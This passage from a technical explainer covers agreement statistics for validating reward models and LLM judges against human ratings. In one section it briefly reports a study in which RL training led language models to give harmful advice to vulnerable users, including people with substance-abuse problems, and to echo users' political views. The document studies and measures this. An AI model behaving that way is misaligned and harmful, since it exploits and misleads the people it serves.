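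To compute alpha, both raters' scores must be on the same scale. If a reward of 0 corresponds to a rating of 1, and a reward of 1 to a rating of 5, the six reward scores become 3.2, 3.4, 3.0, 3.8, 4.6 and 4.2. $D_o$ is 1.57, $D_e$ is 2.72, and alpha is 0.42, about half the Pearson correlation for the same answers. The converted scores are on average 0.87 points higher than the human ratings and cover a narrower range, and alpha counts both differences as disagreement.

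Elangovan and colleagues object to any use of alpha between people and models. Krippendorff designed alpha to measure whether a labelling process is reliable, and he required raters to be interchangeable. People's errors are partly random, so a second rater will often not repeat them, whereas a model's errors tend to be systematic. A high alpha therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is as good as a human rater. The objection is less serious if developers compute alpha for the model and for a person against the same reference and compare the two.

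The intraclass correlation splits the variance in the scores into parts. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ be the variance between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ the variance that comes from some raters scoring higher than others overall, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ the remainder. The version for single raters and absolute agreement, which statisticians write as ICC(2,1), is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

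For the six answers on the common scale, the estimates are 0.78, 0.29 and 0.49, which give an ICC of 0.50. A "consistency" version, which leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ and so ignores a constant difference between raters, gives 0.61. If a paper reports only "ICC", the term could refer to either version.

The intraclass correlation is often more useful for describing the human raters than the reward model. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, uses ICC(2,1) for the reliability of a single reviewer and ICC(2,k), which divides the last two variances by $k$, for the average of $k$ reviewers. For the judge, it reports correlations, the average absolute error, and kappa at the pass mark. It reports all three because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can have a high correlation and still fail students whom people would pass.

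The next table shows how correcting the level changes the statistics. The third column contains the results after a linear conversion that gives the reward scores the same average and spread as the human ratings.

| Statistic | Original scores | After correction | Labels it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 86% | 86% | Choices between two answers |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.69 | 0.69 | Rankings, and ratings with some ties |
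| Spearman's rho | 0.84 | 0.84 | Ratings with many steps, or averages of several ratings |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.86 | 0.86 | Continuous or averaged scores without extreme values |
| Cohen's kappa (good = 3 or more) | 0 | 1 | Yes-or-no labels and other categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.87 | Labels from several raters, including incomplete sets |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.50 | 0.88 | Numerical scores from several raters |

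Small-sample corrections make the last two slightly higher than Pearson's correlation. The conversion here is fitted to the same six ratings it is tested on, which inflates the measured agreement. Developers should fit it on one set of labels and test it on another.

### Right order at the wrong level

Real judges show the same split between order and level. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained language models in three simulated environments and used GPT-4.1 mini to score how harmful their responses became. In the first, a life-coach chatbot talks to people with problems such as substance abuse. In the second, users ask a general chatbot whether to take up something harmful. In the third, the harm is echoing the user's political views. GPT-4.1 mini only measured the results. A different model supplied the training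 rewards, and the researchers did not check that model against people.

To check the judge, the three authors rated 50 responses from each environment on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's scores. They then held out one author at a time and compared both that author's ratings and the judge's scores with the average of the other two authors' ratings, so that both were measured against the same reference.

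| | Alpha, held-out person | Alpha, judge | Spearman, held-out person | Spearman, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 responses | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Life coach | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| General advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.849 |

In every environment, the judge ranked responses at least as consistently as a person did. But on general advice its alpha was far below the person's, because its average rating was 2.5 and people's was 3.3. On political questions the averages were nearly equal, so this difference did not lower its alpha.

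This is hard to see in the figures for all 150 responses. The judge's three separate alphas average 0.72, but the combined alpha is 0.786. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that combining the environments raises alpha by widening the spread of scores. The same thing can happen with checklists. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an easy criterion that 80% of items meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55. If people and the judge have the same rate of "yes" ratings on each criterion, pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.89, mostly because both give "yes" much more often on the easy criterion.

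Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that their judge can track relative changes in harm but not absolute levels. Their main measure is the difference in harm between responses to two groups of users, and they argue that a constant error cancels out in the subtraction. That holds only if the error is the same for both groups, and the ratings provide little evidence that it is, because 142 of the 150 rated responses were to the more easily exploited group. The judge may underrate harm less when a response is harmless, because it cannot score below the bottom of the scale. If people would give 4 to one response and 1 to the other, and the judge gives 3.2 and 1, the difference shrinks from 3 to 2.2.

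Lyu and Thompson found much larger errors of level. They used survey data in which US workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 of these ratings with the scores of 33 judge configurations, which combined several language models with different prompts and training.

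All 33 judges ordered responses better than chance, with a median pairwise accuracy of 63%. But the share of responses they scored 7 or higher ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while workers accepted 61.1%. Pairwise accuracy was 59.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.6% for a fine-tuned judge. Yet Opus scored responses 3.2 points lower than workers on average, and the fine-tuned judge scored them 1.2 points higher. As a result, the reported share of acceptable work would be 3% with Opus and about 90% with the fine-tuned judge.

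A model whose average score is close to the human average can still accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B's scores averaged only 0.12 points above the workers' scores, but it accepted 78.4% of responses. Its scores were more tightly bunched than theirs, so more of them fell just above the cut-off.

Each response had only one worker's rating. Noise in those ratings lowers pairwise accuracy, so the judges may order responses better than the 63% accuracy suggests. But random noise does not explain why one judge scored responses three points lower on average than workers did. We also can't tell from the ratings who was right, since a strict judge may have noticed faults that workers missed. Lyu and Thompson treat the workers' opinion as the thing to measure and make no claim about true quality.

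A change that improves agreement on order can reduce agreement on level. When the fine-tuned judge switched from scoring responses one at a time to scoring about five responses to the same task together, with worked examples in the prompt, its pairwise accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but its correlation with workers' average rating for each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096. This is probably because the judge began to spread each group of responses over the scale according to their rank within the group, so a score was a weaker indication of whether the whole group was good. The correlation also fell on separate data, under criteria the researchers had fixed beforehand, but only this fine-tuned judge showed the effect strongly.

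Correcting the judges' scores afterwards only partly helped. The researchers fitted a curve that converted each judge's scores into workers' average ratings, which removed nearly all of the error in the mean. However, applying the cut-off of 7 to the converted scores still gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of responses accepted. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced this error to 0.1 points or less, but so did using the workers' average acceptance rate for every response, without the judge's scores. A correct overall share therefore does not show that a judge can tell which responses are acceptable.

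Comparing a statistic for agreement on ranking with one for agreement on score levels can also show the source of a disagreement. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, reports Spearman's correlation and Krippendorff's alpha between three LLM judges. For some criteria both were low and nearly equal, which suggests that the judges disagreed about which answers were better, a problem that converting the scores cannot fix.

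### When level matters

Picking the best of several answers to one prompt depends only on how the scores order them. Adding 5 to every score, or squaring scores that are all positive, leaves the same answer on top. A filter that keeps the best 30% of a pool also depends only on order.

Training uses the distances between rewards as well as their order. Eshuijs and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards has no effect. But if a reward model scores three answers 0, 1 and 10 where people would give 1, 2 and 3, training will favour the third answer over the second far more strongly than people's ratings would justify, even though the model's pairwise accuracy is perfect.

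A fixed threshold only works if the reward model's scores are at the right level. If a developer discards every answer that scores below 0.5, they keep all six answers in the example, although people rated half of them 1 or 2. Reward models trained only on comparisons have no fixed level, so developers need some absolute ratings before they can set a threshold for them.

Penalties make the spread of the scores matter. With the penalty for drifting from the original system that Stiennon and colleagues used, training that fully optimises the reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

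$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of A over B rise about 7-fold. If someone doubles all the scores without changing $\beta$, the odds rise about 55-fold. Any agreement statistic that ignores the size of the scores is identical in the two cases. Developers can compensate by adjusting $\beta$, but only if they notice the difference.

The same applies when developers add several rewards together. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 2.0 and 0.9. A wins by 3.2 to 2.9. If the safety model's scores were twice as large, B would win by 3.8 to 3.4, although neither reward model would have changed its ranking. Developers who combine rewards should check how much each reward's scores vary across typical answers, because a reward that varies more has more influence on the total, even if they didn't intend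 to give it more weight.

### Comparing whole courses of action

In reinforcement learning for robots or games, a reward model or hand-written reward function usually scores each step, while people find it easier to judge a whole attempt. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a statistic for this case, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

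$$G(\text{trajectory})=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. People rank a set of trajectories, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between their ranking and the ranking by return. The coefficient can also be used with rankings of probability distributions over trajectories, with expected return in place of return.

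The researchers illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A safe journey has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Driving that crashes 10% of the time and is otherwise safe has an expected return of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50$, or 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the car to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

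The coefficient weights every pair equally, so 0.67 does not show how much the one reversed pair matters. The reward function still leads to the right behaviour if the system can learn to drive without crashing, but if the best it can do is one crash in ten journeys, the reward function will make it drive when people would want it to stay parked.

Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for instance for moving closer to a goal. In potential-based shaping, they assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a trajectory that continues indefinitely, the additions cancel out except for the first:

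$$G_{\text{shaped}}=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=G-\Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If two trajectories start in the same situation, shaping subtracts the same amount from both returns, so their order and the coefficient stay the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed only when the starting situations, or their probabilities, match. For example, if two trajectories have returns of 10 and 8, and their starting situations have potentials of 5 and 0, shaping changes the returns to 5 and 8 and reverses their order. The proof also assumes that the task never ends. If engineers cut trajectories off after 200 steps with $\gamma$ at 0.99, about 13% of the last situation's potential remains in the return.

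The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who work on or study reinforcement learning. They chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average mental workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. They also took less time, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measurement excluded the time needed to rank the trajectories.

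The design favoured the coefficient because the researchers used the same measure, the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, both to produce the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories and to decide which reward function had trained the better agent. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the preferences behind it are accurate, but is less informative about preferences from real people, who make mistakes.

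A sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One author had chosen the better video clip in each of 148 pairs, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five.

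The mean and standard error for the group of five were both 0.20. For success rates between 0 and 1, this means that one person's reward function succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The comparison is therefore between one success among five people and roughly four among six, and the reported p-value of 0.042 is just below the usual threshold. Tuning was also laborious, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

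This led the researchers to train a reward model on the coefficient directly. Counting pairs gives training nothing to follow, because a small change in the scores usually leaves every count the same. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve:

$$L=1-\text{average of}\;\, y\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if people preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The parameter $\alpha$, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's $\alpha$, sets the steepness of the curve. As it grows, each term approaches 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong order, and the average approaches the coefficient.

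The new loss differs from the Bradley–Terry loss mainly on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the preferred trajectory has a return 5 points lower than the other. The Bradley–Terry loss is about 5, and its gradient is close to its maximum size. The new loss is close to its maximum of 2, where the curve is nearly flat, so its gradient is several thousand times smaller. This helps if the label was a mistake, but if the label was correct, the reward model will be slow to learn from it.

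Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels don't change the best solution if each pair is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly and some available reward function matches all the true preferences. The proof applies as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, where the curve becomes a step with no slope to train on, so it does not directly cover the loss engineers would use. In their experiments, the new loss matched or beat the standard one on three simulated control tasks, and it produced more distinct driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. After training with this loss, a high coefficient on the same pairs is no longer independent evidence, so checking the reward model requires pairs it has not seen.

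### What to report

Reporting one measure of rank agreement is enough. For choices between answers to the same prompt, pairwise accuracy is the easiest to interpret, and readers can convert it to tau when there are no ties. For ratings, either Spearman's rho or tau-b is suitable. Developers should also give a confidence interval and state how they grouped the answers and handled ties. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that researchers rarely state such choices.

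Where the level of the scores matters, developers should add a statistic suited to the intended use. If they will apply a threshold, they should report kappa at that threshold, with the four counts. If people will read the scores as ratings, the average difference and the average absolute difference are easier to understand than alpha. In the six-answer example, these are +0.87 and 1.13 points on the five-point scale. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports both differences alongside Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first screens judges by Pearson's correlation, then compares their kappa with that of human annotators, so a judge that orders answers well but labels them differently can fail the second step.

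A scatter plot of reward scores against human ratings shows patterns that neither number can. Elangovan and colleagues recommend charting the underlying labels too, because a single correlation can hide quite different patterns. A plot of the six answers would show that every reward score is at or above 0.5, which explains the kappa of 0. With thousands of answers, a box plot of the reward scores at each human rating is easier to read. For pairwise choices, developers can plot the share of people who preferred the first answer against the difference in reward scores.

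## Allowing for noise in the human labels

Two people often rate the same answer differently, and so does one person who rates it on two different days. Part of the difference comes from fatigue, carelessness or chance. No reward model can predict that part, but it still lowers the agreement statistic. Developers who know how noisy their labels are can work out how high the statistic could have gone and estimate what it would have been without the noise.

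### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose each answer has a true score $T$, the average it would get if every comparable rater rated it. One person's rating is then

$$X = T + e$$

where $e$ is an error that has nothing to do with the true score or with other raters' errors. (Real differences of interpretation count as error here too.) The reliability of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from true scores:

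$$\rho_1=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

A perfect reward model would output $T$ for every answer. The covariance of $T$ and $X$ is $\sigma_T^2$, because the error contributes nothing to it, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X}=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=\sqrt{\rho_1}$$

Noise in human ratings limits how closely even a perfect reward model can correlate with them. This ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability, $\rho_1 = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$, where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of one person's ratings. Two people's ratings of the same answers have a covariance of $\sigma_T^2$, and each set has a variance of $\sigma_X^2$, so their correlation equals $\rho_1$. Developers can therefore estimate the ceiling by correlating two people's ratings and taking the square root. If the ratings correlate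 at 0.40, a perfect reward model would reach a correlation of 0.63 with either person's ratings.

Averaging $J$ ratings per answer divides the error variance by $J$. Putting $\sigma_e^2/J$ into the definition of reliability and simplifying gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_J=\frac{J\rho_1}{1+(J-1)\rho_1}$$

With three ratings per answer, a reliability of 0.40 becomes 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and the ceiling rises to 0.82.

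Noise in the ratings lowers an imperfect reward model's correlation by the same proportion. If the model's scores have a correlation of $c$ with the true scores, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, the observed correlation is $c\sqrt{\rho_J}$. Statisticians call this loss attenuation. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling reverses it. The ceiling for averages of three ratings is 0.82, so an observed correlation of 0.55 corresponds to 0.55/0.82, or about 0.67. The next table shows the correlation that would be observed for this reward model if developers collected more or fewer ratings.

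| Ratings per answer | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The same scores miss a threshold of 0.50 with one rating per answer and pass it with two. Whether a reward model passes a fixed threshold, such as the one in *TrustRoboReward*, therefore depends partly on the number of ratings per answer. Dividing by the ceiling does not change the ranking of reward models tested on the same labels. It mainly helps developers compare results across sets of labels and decide whether a low figure is due to the reward model or the ratings.

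Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, used a ceiling in this second way. They checked a system that predicts from photographs how safe a street feels against 3,669 ratings of 494 images by people in the area. The correlation was only 0.262, while the ceiling given the disagreement between raters was 0.737, so noise in the ratings was not the main problem. A version that had done 44% better on a benchmark reached only 0.250 on the same check, and a low ceiling could not explain that lack of improvement either.

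Collecting many ratings per answer can rule out noise as the main reason for a low correlation, even without a precise estimate of reliability. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of their open-ended answers. Even if a single rating had a reliability of only 0.10, the correlation with the average of 25 could still reach 0.86, so noise cannot account for much of the gap between 1 and the average correlation of 0.33 they found.

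The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. Suppose developers correlate two raters' scores on 50 answers and get 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.61. For averages of three ratings, the ceiling could then be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.91, and the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.97 down to 0.61. With 500 answers, the range for the corrected correlation narrows to between 0.64 and 0.72. Both ranges leave out the uncertainty in the uncorrected correlation of 0.55. A report should therefore give the uncorrected correlation first and the corrected one beside it, with a confidence interval. A corrected value above 1 suggests that the estimate of reliability is too low or that one of the assumptions is wrong.

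Restriction of range also lowers reliability. If developers choose answers whose true scores are half as spread out, a reliability of 0.40 drops to 0.14. Developers therefore cannot use a ceiling estimated from a more varied sample, even if the same people rated both samples.

### The same correction for pairs

For pairwise accuracy, suppose one answer in each pair is better and each person picks it with probability $p$, independently of other people. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

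$$h=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If each person independently picks the better answer with probability $p = 0.85$, two people agree on 74.5% of pairs. A perfect reward model always picks the better answer, so it matches a person's label 85% of the time.

A reward model that is right on a share $a$ of pairs matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$o=ap+(1-a)(1-p)\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{o-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

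An observed accuracy of 72% therefore implies a true accuracy of (0.72 − 0.15)/0.70, or about 81%, which is 4 points below a single person's 85%. If the developers had used the majority vote of three people, the reference labels would have been right 94% of the time, and the same reward model would have scored 78%.

Nobody observes $p$ directly, but rearranging the first equation recovers it from human–human agreement:

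$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on 66.9% of comparisons between news summaries, and the reward model agreed with them on 66.5%. Under the formula, the first figure gives a ceiling of 79% and the second gives a true accuracy of 78%. On these assumptions, the reward model picked the better summary about as often as a single labeller did.

Assuming that all pairs are equally hard is unrealistic and makes the estimated ceiling too high. Suppose people always label one half of the pairs correctly and label the other half correctly 70% of the time. A perfect reward model would match 85% of labels, as before. But two people would now agree on 79% of pairs, and the formula would give a ceiling of 88%. Computing the ceiling separately for easy and hard pairs reduces the error.

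### Why human–human agreement is not the ceiling

A perfect reward model would agree with a person more closely than two people agree with each other, because comparing two people involves two sets of errors and comparing the model with a person involves only one. In the examples above, the correlation is 0.40 between two people and 0.63 between a perfect model and a person. For pairs, the agreement rates are 74.5% and 85%. Developers often treat agreement between people as the most a reward model could achieve, which sets the maximum too low.

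Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives this result for essay grading, where researchers have long used human–human agreement as a reference. The field's standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, a weighted kappa whose penalties grow with the square of the distance between two grades. It is approximately

$$\kappa\approx\frac{r}{1+d}\qquad\text{with}\qquad d=\frac{(\mu_a-\mu_b)^2+(\sigma_a-\sigma_b)^2}{2\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

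where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of grades, $a$ and $b$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their averages and standard deviations. When the averages and spreads match, $d$ is zero and kappa equals the correlation. Otherwise kappa is smaller. The ceiling on kappa is therefore about the same as the ceiling on the correlation, $\sqrt{\rho_J}$, provided the grader's scores have the right level and spread.

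Uto also derives a lower mark, which he calls the human-like ceiling. It is the agreement that a grader with the same amount of error as one person would reach against the average grade:

$$\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_J}$$

When the reference label is an average, another person's correlation with that average is a better baseline than human–human agreement, because the person and the model are compared with the same label. In the example with a reliability of 0.40, one more person would correlate at 0.52 with the average of three ratings. That person must not be one of the three raters, because her own rating would then make up a third of the average and raise the correlation to 0.77.

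In a simulation, Uto generated true grades from 0 to 10 and gave each of two simulated raters an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The two raters had a kappa of 0.48 with each other, but the true grades had a kappa of 0.80 with the raters' average, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.81.

He then calculated the same figures for two sets of real essays. ASAP contains school essays on eight topics, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, graded on six aspects of their writing. The table gives averages over the topics for ASAP and over the aspects for ELLIPSE.

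| Quadratic weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT, a standard language model trained on graded essays | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| A stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |

On ELLIPSE, BERT agreed with the average grade better than two people agreed with each other, but its kappa was still below the human-like mark and 0.28 below the ceiling. Treating human–human agreement as the ceiling would therefore wrongly suggest that BERT had no room to improve. The two stronger models passed the human-like mark on average, though that comparison is less exact because one used slightly different target grades and the other used a different training/test split.

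A reward model may agree with human raters more than they agree with each other only because it is less erratic than a single rater, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that it judges better than people do.

### Uneven numbers of ratings

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes the same number of ratings for every answer and errors of the same size. Real data often break both assumptions. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives an estimate of the ceiling that does without them. If answer $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with a variance of $s_i^2$, the noise in its average has a variance of about $s_i^2/m_i$. Subtracting the mean of these noise variances from the variance of the averages leaves the part that a perfect predictor could explain:

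$$\rho\text{-Perfect}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)-\frac1n\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)}}$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)$ is the variance of the average ratings over all $n$ answers. Suppose it is 1.0, and half of the answers have three ratings each, with a variance of 0.9, while the other half have ten ratings each, with a variance of 1.2. The noise in the averages is then 0.30 for the first half and 0.12 for the second. The mean noise is 0.21, so the ceiling is the square root of 1.0 − 0.21, or about 0.89. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

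If the estimate is right, its square should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split the raters of four datasets into halves and treated each half as a round. For a set of speech clips, the squared estimate was 0.798 and the correlation between the halves was 0.801. For film ratings, where the number of ratings per film ran from 5 to 583, the figures were 0.734 and 0.728. An intraclass correlation that assumes every film has the same number of ratings gave 0.898. The squared estimate was furthest off for SOMOS, a set of synthetic speech, at 0.258 against a correlation of 0.297.

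SOMOS also shows that having many ratings per clip does not guarantee reliable labels. It has about 18 per clip, yet when Cumlin split each clip's ratings in two, the halves correlated at only 0.28. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full set has a reliability of 0.44, which limits a model's expected correlation with the average ratings to 0.66.

The validation gives weaker support for the assumption that raters' errors are unrelated, which the estimate requires. Cumlin reports that the covariance between the two halves' errors was below $10^{-18}$ in every dataset. Real data would give a larger value by chance, so the near-zero value probably follows from how he calculated it. Splitting one round of rating also cannot reveal errors that all the raters share, since both halves would contain them.

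The paper's main application is a test of DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate the sound quality of a speech clip, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. Cumlin computed the ceiling and the model's correlation with the average ratings, both for all clips and for three kinds of clip. The last column of the table is a separate calculation.

| Clips | Observed | Ceiling | Observed divided by ceiling | Expected from spread alone |
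|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 | – |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Cumlin concludes that noisy ratings explain only part of the low correlation on clips with bursty distortions, and that the model also needs improvement there. The first conclusion is right, because a model that did as well on these clips as on the whole set, relative to the ceiling, would have had a correlation of 0.64 on them rather than 0.392.

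DNSMOS Pro may be no less accurate on clips with bursty distortions than on others, because the bursty clips may also differ less in quality. If raters' errors are equally large for every kind of clip, a low ceiling on the correlation means that the true scores span a narrow range. The restriction-of-range formula then gives the correlation to expect from a model whose own errors are also equally large for every kind of clip. For bursty distortions, that correlation is 0.40, almost exactly the observed value. Comparing a correlation with its ceiling accounts for noisy ratings but not for a narrow range of quality, so developers who want to find a reward model's weak spots should also compare the size of its errors.

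### Agreement on the items where people are unanimous

Elangovan and colleagues worry instead that noisy labels make a model look as good as people when it isn't. One of their tests uses MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had Claude 3 Sonnet label each item 20 times and took its most common answer. They then grouped the items by how many of the five people had chosen the majority label, and computed Krippendorff's alpha for each group.

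| People who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between Sonnet and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Sonnet falls well short of people on the items where the human raters were unanimous, although it seems to match them over all items. The researchers conclude that the disputed items create the illusion of a match.

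They are right to distrust the match, because it compares individual people with one another but compares Sonnet with a majority vote. The vote is less noisy than any individual's label, which favours Sonnet by the argument about ceilings.

The comparison on unanimous items is unfair to the model. The researchers selected those items because all five people agreed, so an alpha of 1.00 between them is true by construction. A sixth person from the same pool would sometimes have disagreed with the other five and also scored less than 1.00. The comparison on disputed items favours the model. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, any third label matches one of them, so a random labeller agrees with people more than they agree with each other, as the researchers' own simulation shows.

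A fair comparison needs a rater whose label plays no part in selecting the items, and the published shares are enough to make one. Hold out each of the five people in turn, and keep the cases in which the other four agree:

- On the 58% of items with a unanimous label, the other four always agree, and the held-out person always matches them.
- On the 25% with a four-to-one split, the other four agree only if the held-out person is the dissenter. That happens one time in five, or in 5% of all cases, and the dissenter never matches.

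The held-out person therefore matches the others in 58 of 63 cases, or 92%. Sonnet matches them in about 88% of the same cases, since it agreed with 89% of unanimous labels and 78% of four-to-one majorities. On clear items, then, Sonnet trails the held-out person by about 4 percentage points, not the 11 points between 89% and 100%.

For SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, this calculation gives 91% for the held-out person and 80% for Sonnet. Elangovan and colleagues' conclusion still holds for this dataset, because Sonnet does make many more mistakes than people on items that people find clear. Sorting items by human agreement is worth doing because it can reveal this kind of gap, as long as the human figure compared with the model's comes from a held-out rater.

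The choice of reference label can also affect which model looks best. On the summaries whose relevance people disagreed about most, Mistral Large's ratings correlated better than Sonnet's with the median rating (rank correlation 0.42 against 0.36) but worse with a single annotator's ratings (0.19 against 0.22). With about 300 summaries, neither difference is large enough to be sure of, which is a reason not to choose a judge based on such items.

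### Testing whether a model could replace a rater

Two statistical tests build the held-out rater into the procedure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a practical question: would a researcher lose anything by using an LLM in place of one more human annotator? The test takes at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items, with labels from several people on each item. It has five steps:

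1. Hold out one person.
2. For each item, measure how closely the held-out person's label matches the remaining people's labels, and do the same for the LLM's label.
3. Count the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person ($\rho_f$), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM ($\rho_h$). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin $\varepsilon$.
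5. Repeat for every person, correct for the number of tests, and pass the LLM if it wins against at least half of the people.

The hypotheses in the fourth step are

$$H_0:\ \rho_f\le\rho_h-\varepsilon\qquad\qquad H_1:\ \rho_f>\rho_h-\varepsilon$$

The margin represents the money and effort that an LLM saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

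The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM and an expert tie 70 times, the LLM does better 12 times and the expert does better 18 times. The LLM does at least as well as the expert on a share of 0.82 of the items, and the expert does at least as well as the LLM on 0.88. The difference is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.055. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.06 − 0.20)/0.055, or −2.6, and the LLM passes. With a margin of 0.1, the statistic is −0.7, and the LLM does not pass. Passing therefore means that the LLM is not worse than a person by more than the margin the researcher chose in advance.

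Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to what a reward model does. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time but did not win against any of the three experts. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because a small or noisy sample makes the test hard to pass however good the LLM is. Each expert had labelled only about 80 items, and each item had about two labels, so holding out one expert often left a single label to compare with.

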